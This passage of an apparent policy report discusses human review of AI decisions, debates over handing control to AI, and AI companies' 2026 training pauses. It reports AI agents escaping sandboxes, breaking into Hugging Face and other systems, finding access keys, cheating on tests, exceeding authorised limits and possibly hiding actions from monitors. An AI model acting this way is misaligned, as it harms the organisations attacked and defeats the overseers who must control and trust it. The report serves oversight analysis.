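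American safety regulation provides examples of better design. Railway rules require engineers who design automatic train controls to keep the operator actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time and to give enough warning before the operator must act. Companies must record their assumptions about human performance so that they can later compare them with what happens. Nuclear regulators have 563 pages of guidance on control rooms, alarms and displays. Makers of some medical devices must show by testing that the intended users can operate them effectively.

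These rules show that regulators can specify a reviewer's working conditions in detail. However, Crootof and colleagues don't measure how many accidents the rules prevented, and they acknowledge that such heavy regulation may cost too much where mistakes do not injure or kill anyone. They also criticised the 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act because it did not require organisations using a high-risk system to train its overseers. The final Act does require this training.

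### Which remedies have evidence

Some of the best evidence supports asking reviewers to decide before they see the AI system's answer. Green cites experiments, including one of his own, in which people made better use of an algorithm after committing to a preliminary judgement. At the lender, this would also keep officers in practice and produce a record of how often they and the system disagree. But it takes nearly as long as deciding without AI, so a firm that wants review to save labour will dislike it.

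Dividing the work between people and software may help too. A lender could let software check payslips and calculate debts while officers judge explanations for a missed payment. The 2024 meta-analysis found only three experiments that assigned separate parts of a task in advance, too few to show a benefit. In the 2026 analysis, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, whether measured against people alone or against the better of the person and the software. This is promising, but the studies also differed in other ways that could explain the result.

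The evidence conflicts on whether AI explanations help. The 2024 analysis found that they made no significant difference, and Green found cases where they did harm, but the 2026 analysis found that they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. Explanations from generative AI may be more useful than those from older systems, but they may also be more persuasive when they are wrong, and an average effect would hide this.

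Airport security has long used seeded test cases, which are deliberate errors mixed in with real work. Software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener notices. Anthropic's experiment used the same idea. Seeded cases measure attention well, but there is little evidence on whether they make people who review AI decisions more careful.

The measurement also needs enough cases. If an officer catches five of ten seeded errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 81%. If the officer catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to about 40–60%. Adding five seeded files a day to an officer's usual 240 would increase the work by about 2% and provide roughly 100 results a month. The lender's software would have to withdraw each seeded file before it affected anyone.

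Override rates are easy to record, but a low rate is ambiguous, as the lender's example showed. Some official guidance treats constant agreement as a sign that nobody is really reviewing the recommendations. Green warns that pressure to disagree more often won't help if people disagree in the wrong cases. An officer who must reject 5% of recommendations can meet the quota by rejecting every twentieth one, regardless of its merits. Seeded files solve much of this problem if they include correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, because the lender can then estimate both *c* and *h* from the formula above.

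There is better evidence that having no workload limits does harm than there is on where to set them. At the software company described earlier, the load on each reviewer doubled, and most of the extra reviews were approvals without comment. No study gives a safe number of loan files per day. A lender could find one by varying the load and measuring how many seeded errors its officers catch.

### What would make review more than a signature

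A review rule aimed at catching errors would have to make the lender do at least the following:

1. State which errors the officer is supposed to catch.
2. Test officers on past files with known outcomes before using the AI system, and show that they and the system together make fewer or less harmful mistakes than the system alone.
3. Give officers the whole file, including facts the system did not use, and have them record a judgement before they see its recommendation.
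4. Limit daily files to a number at which officers passed the test.
5. Keep testing with seeded files, and report to the regulator how many errors officers catch and how many correct decisions they overturn.
6. Forbid penalties for reasonable overrides, and hold managers responsible for the workload and the choice of system.

The fifth requirement needs a consequence for failure. If officers catch too few seeded errors for, say, two months in a row, their reviews should stop counting as human decisions until they pass again. Otherwise the lender could report bad results indefinitely and carry on as before.

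Under this rule, the lender would need the three officers mentioned earlier to review its daily refusals, at ten minutes a file. If they only glanced at the system's recommendation for two minutes, one officer could do the work with time left over. The fuller review takes five times as much labour, not counting testing, which is a reason to require it for refusals and dismissals but not for every routine choice.

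Some reviewers will fail the test however well the lender treats them, because the AI system is better at the task. More training may then help little. The regulator would have to choose between keeping the system out of those decisions and letting it make them alone. If the system decides alone, the lender would be liable for the results, rather than an officer who could not have changed them.

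## Whether people should keep decisions that AI makes better or faster

Once an AI system judges loans better than any officer the lender can train, accuracy is no longer a reason to have people decide. Opponents of a guaranteed human role have two main arguments. The competition argument is a prediction that no guarantee can last, because organisations that keep people deciding will lose to those that don't. The competence argument is a moral claim that there should be no guarantee, since lives or money are lost when a person has to make a decision that AI would make better. Someone can accept either argument without the other.

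### The competition argument

Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, sets out the competition argument in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay adapted from a lecture he gave at Harvard on 22 October 2026. He speaks for himself in it and not for the company. He imagines a business whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts, allocate capital and manufacture goods with almost no human labour. In steps, the argument is:

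1. The AI systems do this work better than people, including people who use AI themselves.
2. Human involvement therefore only slows the business down.
3. Slower businesses lose to faster ones, so owners and managers have a strong incentive to stop deciding.
4. The same thing happens throughout the world economy, and nothing prevents it.
5. People therefore lose control of the economy, and markets may come to serve the demands of machines as much as those of people.

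Dean Ball rejects the belief that AI will sideline humans, which he calls a "silent consensus" in the AI industry. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people hold this belief because they think the outcome is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

No business like the one in the first premise exists yet, and forecasts differ on what is coming. *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* predicts that within 20 years AI systems will make up 99% of the workforce in business, government and the armed forces. In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades, because organisations adopt technology more slowly than researchers improve it. The forecasts disagree less about timing than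 about who will be in control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and to spend more of their working time controlling AI. But their forecast is for AI that falls short of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at almost everything), a concept they consider incoherent as usually defined, so it offers little guidance if such systems arrive.

Ball adds that believers in the consensus have been wrong about timing. He said that if someone had described today's AI systems to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted much more unemployment than there is. But employment is an imperfect measure of control. At the software company described earlier, the number of active developers grew while people reviewed a smaller share of the code.

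Vaccaro and colleagues' results show that the second premise already holds for some tasks. But the managers of a whole business also choose its aims, and no measure of speed or accuracy can show that they should stop doing so.

The strength of the third premise depends on how much a human decision costs relative to what is at stake. At the costs assumed earlier, a 10% floor adds $2 to the average cost of judging an application. If the lender grants 70% of applications and the average loan is $10,000, that comes to about $2.90 per loan, or 0.03% of the money lent. Having officers decide every application would add about $29 per loan, or 0.3%. Few borrowers would change lenders over that, though some would switch to get an answer in minutes. However, for a business that sells online advertisements at a fraction of a cent each, a human decision would cost far more than the price of the ad.

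Slower growth hurts a company more than a fixed cost does. Suppose one AI company improves its models by 3% a month, and another, which keeps people making the decisions, improves its models by 2%. After five years, the first company's models are about 80% better than the second's. The competition argument is therefore much stronger for AI research than for lending.

The fourth premise is weakest inside a single country. When every airline must employ two pilots, none loses business to another because of the rule, and a minimum human share of decisions that covers every lender to a country's residents would work the same way. The premise is harder to dismiss between rival states, because no common legislature binds them. Jeff Giesea's *Is human control over AI even possible?* applies it to war, drawing on the fighter pilot and theorist John Boyd, who described combat as a repeated cycle of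 observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The pilot who completes the cycle faster wins, and software can complete it in milliseconds. This is a good reason to automate the interception of a missile but a poor reason to automate the decision to start a war, which usually allows more time and where a fast mistake is much worse than a slow one.

According to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), Ball wrote in September that experts can no longer guarantee, or soon won't be able to guarantee, that the most capable systems will not do dangerous and unpredictable things. He asked why he should envy another country for being faster to build machines it can't control either. His argument removes the incentive to race only for governments that share his view of the danger, because a government that expects to control its systems still has a reason to go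 faster.

### Ball's case for human primacy

Ball also thinks human control is worth keeping for its own sake. According to The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, he argued that people are justified in keeping control of society and civilisation because they built them. He said AI systems may "join that conversation", but it should remain a "human conversation", an attitude he called "human chauvinism". He hopes that people will use AI to ask bolder questions and become "a man expanded", a phrase quoted in the Crimson.

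The Salient agrees that people should stay in control but finds Ball's reasons inadequate. It objects that he values human activity only because it is human, and never explains what makes human life good, such as the freedom to choose and the virtue to choose well. Greater knowledge would not make the head of an AI company care more about other people's autonomy. This is a fair criticism of the argument from history, since building something does not prove that one should run it forever. It does less damage to the general case for human control, because democracies do not make people prove their virtue before they vote.

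The Salient also attacks Ball's remedy. It reports that he would have government and industry agree not to build the most dangerous systems, limit knowledge of AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry. It argues that this would probably create a state-backed monopoly that includes OpenAI, in which most people lose their freedom to other people instead of to machines. In the Crimson's report, Ball departs from liberalism only if autonomous AI companies begin to beat human competitors, in which case "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". That sounds more like a warning than a programme, but the Salient is right that there is a difficulty, because a body strong enough to stop everyone else from handing decisions to AI would hold a great deal of power itself. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) had treated the design of such institutions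 as an open question, asking how to restructure a free society so that it preserves individual rights and agency.

### The competence argument

The competence argument does not depend on rivals:

1. In some kinds of decision, an AI system makes fewer or less harmful mistakes than people do, with or without its help.
2. Some of those mistakes kill people or cost them a lot of money.
3. A rule that keeps people deciding therefore causes deaths and losses that the AI system would have prevented.
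4. Nothing that people gain from the rule outweighs this harm.
5. The law should therefore not guarantee people a role in those decisions.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, came close to this position in February 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, he told *The New York Times* that people would really want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

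The harm in the third premise depends on how many decisions the rule covers. Suppose a group of hospitals makes 100,000 decisions a year about which patients to treat first, and people get 1% of them wrong while an AI system gets 0.6% wrong. Reserving all the decisions for people would cause 400 extra mistakes a year, while reserving a random 10% of them would cause 40.

The floor might also prevent some mistakes. Suppose a faulty update raises the system's error rate to 5%. Without a floor, the system would make about 370 extra mistakes in a month. If staff noticed within a week that its results had become worse than those of the human deciders, it would make about 75. The floor would then have prevented roughly 290 mistakes, about as many as it causes in seven years. But regular audits might reveal the fault just as quickly without a floor, and then the floor would bring much less benefit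 for the 40 mistakes it causes each year.

The claim that AI makes better decisions needs evidence for each kind of decision, and test scores may overstate how well a system performs. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A hospital would therefore want to know how patients fared when the system was used, as well as how it scored on tests before purchase.

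The premise also assumes that people agree on what a better decision is. A patient's later condition can show whether a hospital was right to treat her first, but no test can show how a country should divide its budget between hospitals and schools, because people who agree on all the facts may still want different things. An AI system could predict the effects of each budget more accurately than a minister and still have no right to choose one.

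### The dispute of November 2026

The leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly about both kinds of decision in November 2026. Early in the month, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." He also addressed the competence argument, saying that curing cancer was "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing "all agency and control and voice in the future". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

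Three days later, the news site Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. According to a summary in the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, some employees associated with Amodei believed that people will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. Critics told Axios that people could lose their free will as a result. Anthropic disputed the portrayal. A spokesperson said that Amodei had repeatedly called for human control of AI and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

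Amodei replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and separated two questions that he thought Axios had confused.

Amodei compared rule by AI to autocracy, whose advocates have claimed since ancient times that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He doubts this, but wrote that even if it were true, people should not give up "legitimacy or self-determination" to become safer or more efficient. In his view, the same argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

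On automating particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, he called his view mixed. He expects automation to save many lives, but had four reservations:

- Recursive self-improvement with too little human involvement may outpace people's ability to control AI or adjust to it.
- Some uses may destroy jobs so quickly that it makes sense to slow or stop them.
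- People may be unable to trust AI systems' work on alignment, the research that aims to make AI do what people intend.
- People may simply prefer to do some things themselves, even if AI does them better.

Amodei also accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He wrote that they repeat slogans about human control while selling products that automate as much as Anthropic's do. Matt Blaszczyk had made a similar complaint about politicians and companies a year earlier in *Confronting Empty Humanism in AI Policy* (2025), arguing that humanist language is easy to adopt but hard to put into practice. Amodei's accusation is plausible, since OpenAI and Meta also sell systems that act with little supervision. But Anthropic had gone public a week before he made it, and had told investors in its prospectus that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions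 to its code in September and that each new Claude model speeds up work on the next. Amodei accepted that "we may want limits" on that process but did not say where they should be.

The Straits Times' report, from the news agency AFP, points out that he did not address his earlier remarks, including the February statement about life-critical cases and a late 2024 prediction that AI systems "will be the leaders" and will order people and other AI systems around. The prediction does not contradict the post, because predicting something is different from wanting it. The February statement may not either, because "life-critical" cases could mean tasks such as steering a car. Mowshowitz checked the post against Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent with them. The closest match he found to the view Axios described was a slide from a 2023 company presentation. It is still unclear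 what Anthropic's employees believe, because unnamed sources described their views and the company disputes the description.

### When a task becomes government

Amodei's distinction is easy to apply to a driverless car but difficult to apply to the lender. Judging one application is a task, but a single model that judged most of a country's applications would largely determine who could buy a house or start a business, even though no one had decided that it should govern. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen entirely through such tasks. Amodei concedes that there are countless hard cases and that no single decision-maker should settle them all. One is fully autonomous weapons, which he says might one day be needed to defend democracy. That reason is a form of the competition argument, although he refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's existing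 models in such weapons.

Defenders of the competence argument can also point out that democracies already give unelected experts power over important matters. A central bank sets interest rates, and voters cannot immediately overrule it. If that is legitimate, an elected parliament could presumably appoint an AI system to do the same job. The best answer is that parliament can change the bank's mandate, replace its governors or abolish it. On this view, people can legitimately delegate a decision only if they can take it back, so they cannot legitimately vote to give up their say over it permanently.

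This gives the legitimacy argument a practical test. The lender's automated decisions pass as long as the law can still change the lending criteria and enough people know how to judge credit without the system. A statute that lets people take over the work is not enough if nobody is able to do it. A small staff of officers who decide some cases unaided might do more to meet this test than requiring human approval for each loan.

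### Whether control can last

Mowshowitz doubts that anyone has a plan for keeping control. He believes most AI companies and their leaders know that people do not want to hand over control, but he thinks they have nothing better to offer. Every alternative he knows of involves something worse or would soon collapse, except not building superintelligent AI at all. Competition is one reason to expect such a collapse, since an organisation that restrains its superintelligent systems may fall behind one that does not. But he is describing only the alternatives he has found so far, and he asks for a better plan. Not building superintelligent AI could also fail as a solution if a single country built it anyway, so it depends on agreements of the kind a later section covers.

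The computer scientist Boaz Barak is more hopeful. In *Six thoughts on AI safety* (2025), he argued that developers should train AI to comply with instructions instead of giving it human values, that detecting bad behaviour matters more than preventing it, and that humanity could survive even an unaligned superintelligence. In a later proposal, which Mowshowitz summarises, people would stay in control by using AI systems to monitor others. Trustworthy systems would also have to stay ahead of untrustworthy ones, so that no untrustworthy system became capable enough to endanger the world.

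Monitoring has to improve as fast as the danger grows. Suppose AI systems' attempts at something dangerous double every six months, while each year better monitoring halves the share of attempts it misses. After two years there are 16 times as many attempts and monitors miss a quarter of the share they missed before, so four times as many attempts succeed. If attempts doubled only once a year, the number that succeed would stay the same. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path. His plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz says he knows of no good way to set or enforce one.

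Christiano thinks none of the available fixes for cheating and deception is reliable yet. If developers train monitors by the same methods as the systems being monitored, the monitors may have the same faults. This is a serious objection to relying on Barak's plan today, but it doesn't show that monitoring can never work. Barak's practical position is also closer to Mowshowitz's than it first appears. Barak would limit how fast AI advances and Mowshowitz would limit how far, but either limit would have to bind companies that would rather ignore it.

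### Values and feasibility

In *Изкуственият интелект може да ни направи по-богати от всякога*, a *New York Times* column reprinted in Bulgarian, Ezra Klein asks Americans to imagine a button that would make China the world's unrivalled leading power. In return they would become richer than ever, with new medicines, cheap energy and perhaps no need to work, but they could never get their former power back. He then puts AI in China's place. Since people would receive everything they were promised, the only reason left to refuse is that control matters in itself. That is a question of values, so no experiment could prove either choice wrong.

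Altman, Wang, Ball and Amodei all say they would refuse a handover, and Barak and Mowshowitz also oppose one. The only people in the dispute who reportedly favour one are the unnamed Anthropic employees. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether businesses without people will outcompete those with them, whether monitoring can keep up, and whether anyone can enforce a limit. Evidence could in principle settle those questions. It could also settle whether an AI system makes fewer mistakes than a doctor, but not how many extra mistakes are acceptable to keep doctors in practice.

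People can also expect a handover to AI that they don't want. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says some people who build AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel they cannot stop on their own. Someone in that position may say a handover is inevitable while hoping it isn't. A government that asked AI companies only what they expect would miss that hope.

Legislators have to act before the evidence is in, so they must decide who carries the burden of proof. In *Society Is Not Software*, Brad Littlejohn draws on the conservative thinker Edmund Burke to argue that innovators should have to show that a change is safe, because it is easier to break a thing than to put it back together. By that reasoning, how easily people can take a decision back from AI matters as much as how well AI makes it. If a country stops having people judge loans too early, it may have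 to train a generation of loan officers with nobody left to teach them, whereas keeping people in that role for five years too long loses it some money in those years.

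## Pauses that AI companies impose on themselves

Under Littlejohn's burden of proof, an AI company would have to stop whenever it could not show that its next step was safe. Some companies have promised something close to this. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped part of their work after their models broke into other organisations' computers, but neither stopped developing AI.

A developer can pause a model's training, testing, internal use or release to customers while the other activities continue. Most of the pauses in 2026 affected reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the successful attempts. OpenAI considers RL on its most capable models especially risky because the models may have tools and network connections during training.

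To pause any of its work, a company needs a trigger, a way to detect it, someone with authority to order the stop, and a condition for resuming. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system the company set up that summer. Software inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each piece of text, and passes suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

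A stop could therefore take about an hour. Anthropic's agents averaged 45 checked actions an hour each in August, and at that rate 1,000 agents would take 45,000 actions before the stop. The rule favours caution, because the teams can stop a run without proving danger. But somebody still has to answer the page, so this is a power to switch off rather than an approval gate. The monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

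The condition for resuming is harder to get right. In July 2026 OpenAI restored its staff's access to a model that works on long tasks, after adding a monitor that could pause a session. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI tested the safeguards by replaying situations in which the model had done things its developers did not intend. The safeguards caught far more of those actions than before. The test was a real one because the monitor could have failed it, but it covered only kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

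### The written promises

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause in September 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted models into safety levels, based on those for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and each level required stronger protections. If its models became dangerous enough to need protections that Anthropic did not yet have, the company would pause training more powerful models until those protections were in place. The policy allowed an exception in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

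In May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a similar set of commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each agreed to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But the companies chose these levels themselves, judged for themselves whether a model had reached them, and faced no penalty for breaking their commitments.

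OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases one. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI halts further development of a Critical model until it has specified those safeguards. It can therefore end the halt by specifying the safeguards and deciding that it has met the specification. OpenAI also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

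Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Anthropic might still delay a dangerous model if it had a significant lead over its competitors, but not if they were close behind. It committed instead to publishing safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, which might make the world less safe. It also said that tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, that a single company probably could not provide some of the strongest protections, such as security against theft by a determined state, and that governments had been slow to act. Chris Painter, policy director at METR, told *Time* that he understood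 the change but saw it as a bad sign. He worried that danger could build up gradually without setting off an alarm if there were no fixed thresholds.

Anthropic's first reason is a form of the competition argument, and it is partly convincing, because a rival's model does not become safer when Anthropic stops work. However, the new condition removes the promise when it would matter most, since companies in a close race have the strongest incentive to neglect safety. The argument also applies mainly to long pauses of all a company's development. A company can stop one kind of training for a few weeks without falling behind, and Anthropic did so less than six months after dropping the promise.

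### The pauses of 2026

The table leaves out the suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which the next section covers.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July and August | Agents attacked Hugging Face during a test | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet; RL on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks for the RL; it varied for other work | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
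| OpenAI's largest planned RL run | The same attack, and signs that its Astra model had Critical hacking ability | That run, while smaller ones continued | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, July and August | Claude models broke into three organisations during tests | Outside and in-house hacking tests of unreleased models; higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, but only briefly for in-house tests; some RL environments stayed off for longer | New safeguards |
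| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached an outside chatbot | Training of the most capable models, and tests and internal use with tools | 11 days | Repairs, attacks on its own defences, and no internet access in training |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | The release planned for October | Open-ended | Meeting OpenAI's own standard |

In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with some of their safeguards turned down. The agents escaped from their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also broke into four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI says an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

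The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that, on the same day, OpenAI shut down the service that ran isolated programs for its training. This was a week after the attack had ended, and Hugging Face had noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

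OpenAI then restarted its research one workload at a time, as each met the new security rules. On 7 August, in a matter unrelated to the attack, it found that its tests could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. According to Axios' *Exclusive: OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. It also voluntarily told the White House. Some of Astra's training and testing continued because it already met the stricter rules.

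OpenAI announced the two-week RL pause on 18 August. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026) quotes Sam Altman's explanation that "model progress is now extremely rapid" and that OpenAI had always said it would act if models advanced faster than safety work. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted its largest run on 28 August but held back some smaller experiments. On 1 September it classed Astra as Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It began releasing the model two days later, 27 days after first raising the alarm.

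Anthropic paused outside testing and some AI training after a similar failure. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests, in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the models were running without their usual safeguards and reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had resumed outside testing after adding safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) says most of its reinforcement learning had also resumed, though some high-risk environments remained off.

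Earlier that month, on 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had been pausing some training itself. The two statements may be compatible, since Anthropic halted particular environments rather than all RL on its latest models. But people outside the company could not have known this in mid-August, when they were comparing the two companies' caution.

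### The September pause and what followed

On 20 September another OpenAI agent got out of its training environment. The environment should have had no internet access, but the agent used a configuration error to reach a chatbot run by another company. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with any testing or internal use that involved tools. This pause was broader than the summer's RL pause, which had applied only to models intended for release.

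Accounts of the cause differ. The Insider's *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* links the pause to news that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their tasks on US government websites and had found developers' access keys on one of them. OpenAI attributes the pause to the configuration error. Both may have contributed, but a company that explains its own pause can choose which failure to give as the reason.

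The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. OpenAI gave this date 22 days later, on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. After July it had cut most of the connections between its training systems and the internet, but had kept some for services that measured performance, kept logs and checked identities. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, the agents found weaknesses in almost every one of these services and could use them to get limited internet access. They also escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and found ways to send messages between tasks that OpenAI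 had meant to isolate. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided to train its frontier models with no internet access until it considers its safeguards adequate. It says the agents found no route out that they could easily have used without its monitors detecting them.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that an outside pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published on 22 October, found further weaknesses. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not verified this. By then the company had also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

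OpenAI published its latest detailed statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, on 18 November. It covers containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them, and protecting against misuse after release. OpenAI appears not to have announced another training pause by early December.

GPT-6.1 Astra is different because OpenAI held back the release but not the work that led to it. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". In internal tests, it had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to launch within weeks. Holding back a release protects customers, but it does less about the danger that appeared in July and September, when internal models got out during testing and training.

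### Who can order a stop

OpenAI's strongest formal safeguard is a committee that does not belong to its commercial arm. A nonprofit foundation controls the public benefit corporation that runs the business. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that OpenAI made in exchange for the state's agreement not to oppose this structure:

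- The foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of its stockholders.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order protective measures, including a halt to a release that OpenAI's own thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not sit on the corporation's board.

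The committee oversees development as well as release, so its power to order protective measures might include stopping a training run. But the commitments mention only a halt to releases, and the incidents of 2026 happened before release. The two boards can also share most of their members, since the foundation needed only two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on both, and had a year to find them.

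OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names nobody with the power to stop training, though it provides for response teams to contain incidents and a board committee to review major changes to the framework. In practice, the teams on call can pause a single activity, and executives seem to decide on larger pauses. OpenAI's August and September accounts of the summer pauses do not mention any order from the committee.

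Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so the law requires its directors to balance stockholders' interests against its public purpose. This is a weaker duty than the one OpenAI accepted on safety. Since November 2026 Anthropic's stockholders have included the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can elect a majority of the directors. It could therefore replace a board that refused to stop something dangerous, but this would take far longer than containing an agent that had escaped. Before version 3.0, Anthropic's policy made a designated officer responsible for approving relevant decisions on training and release, so a specific person could refuse.

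The evidence here only partly supports the charge that companies answer to investors. OpenAI said its new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and nothing in the published accounts shows an investor preventing or shortening a pause. OpenAI's two pauses of known length took up 25 of the 73 days between 20 July and 1 October, though each covered only part of its work. But investors can tolerate a few weeks' delay much more easily than a year's. The clearest evidence of commercial pressure is in the written policies, where both companies left themselves room to do less if a competitor did less.

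### Companies that check themselves

The charge that companies set their own terms is much better supported. OpenAI decided that its training environment was safe enough to restart its largest run on 28 August. An agent in training reached the internet 23 days later, though not necessarily from that run. OpenAI then staged attacks on its own systems and found many more ways out. Its conditions for resuming in August had evidently been too weak. An outside inspector might have missed the same flaws, but would have had less reason to accept a quick answer.

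Anthropic has acknowledged a similar failure. In its later assessment of the summer's incidents, it says that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise with no legitimate solution, but says that reliably finding the most worrying behaviour before release is still difficult. A company can keep a promise to pause only if its tests can detect the conditions that are meant to trigger the pause.

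A company can also change its rules while they apply to it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, when Astra was close to the framework's highest threshold. OpenAI said it wanted the rules to cover more of the training process, which would make them stricter. But Anthropic's rewrite in February removed a restriction, and no outsider could have prevented either change. ETV Bharat, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI dissolved the central team that judged whether its models posed severe risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each kind of risk now reported to its head of safety.

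The pauses show that a leading developer can stop some of its work. OpenAI halted some of its most valuable work twice in one summer and autumn, and then gave up a planned release. Its own tests prompted both the slowdown of Astra in August and the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, so it did not act only after public embarrassment. But the longest stop with a known end was the hold on OpenAI's largest training run, which lasted less than six weeks even if it began on the day the company traced the attack. None of these cases shows what a company would do if making a model safe took a year and its rivals kept going.

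A company could make a promise to pause more credible without giving up much speed by naming the person who can stop training, publishing the conditions for resuming before it resumes, and announcing the end of a pause as promptly as its start. Letting an outsider confirm that it has met those conditions would be a bigger concession. Amodei has proposed stationing outside evaluators inside AI companies, which a later section examines. Without authority over the company, evaluators with access could report that it had resumed too soon but could not make it stop again.

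## Government powers over models, chips and data centres

Only a government can force an AI company to stop. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to order an AI model off the European market. In June an order from the US government led Anthropic to take two models offline worldwide. Both powers mainly affect models that customers can already use. Governments could also act earlier, on the chips and data centres that a developer needs to train a model.

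### What the European Commission can order

The EU's AI Act has set rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, since August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs.

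The Commission's AI Office can proceed in four steps. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains the first two.

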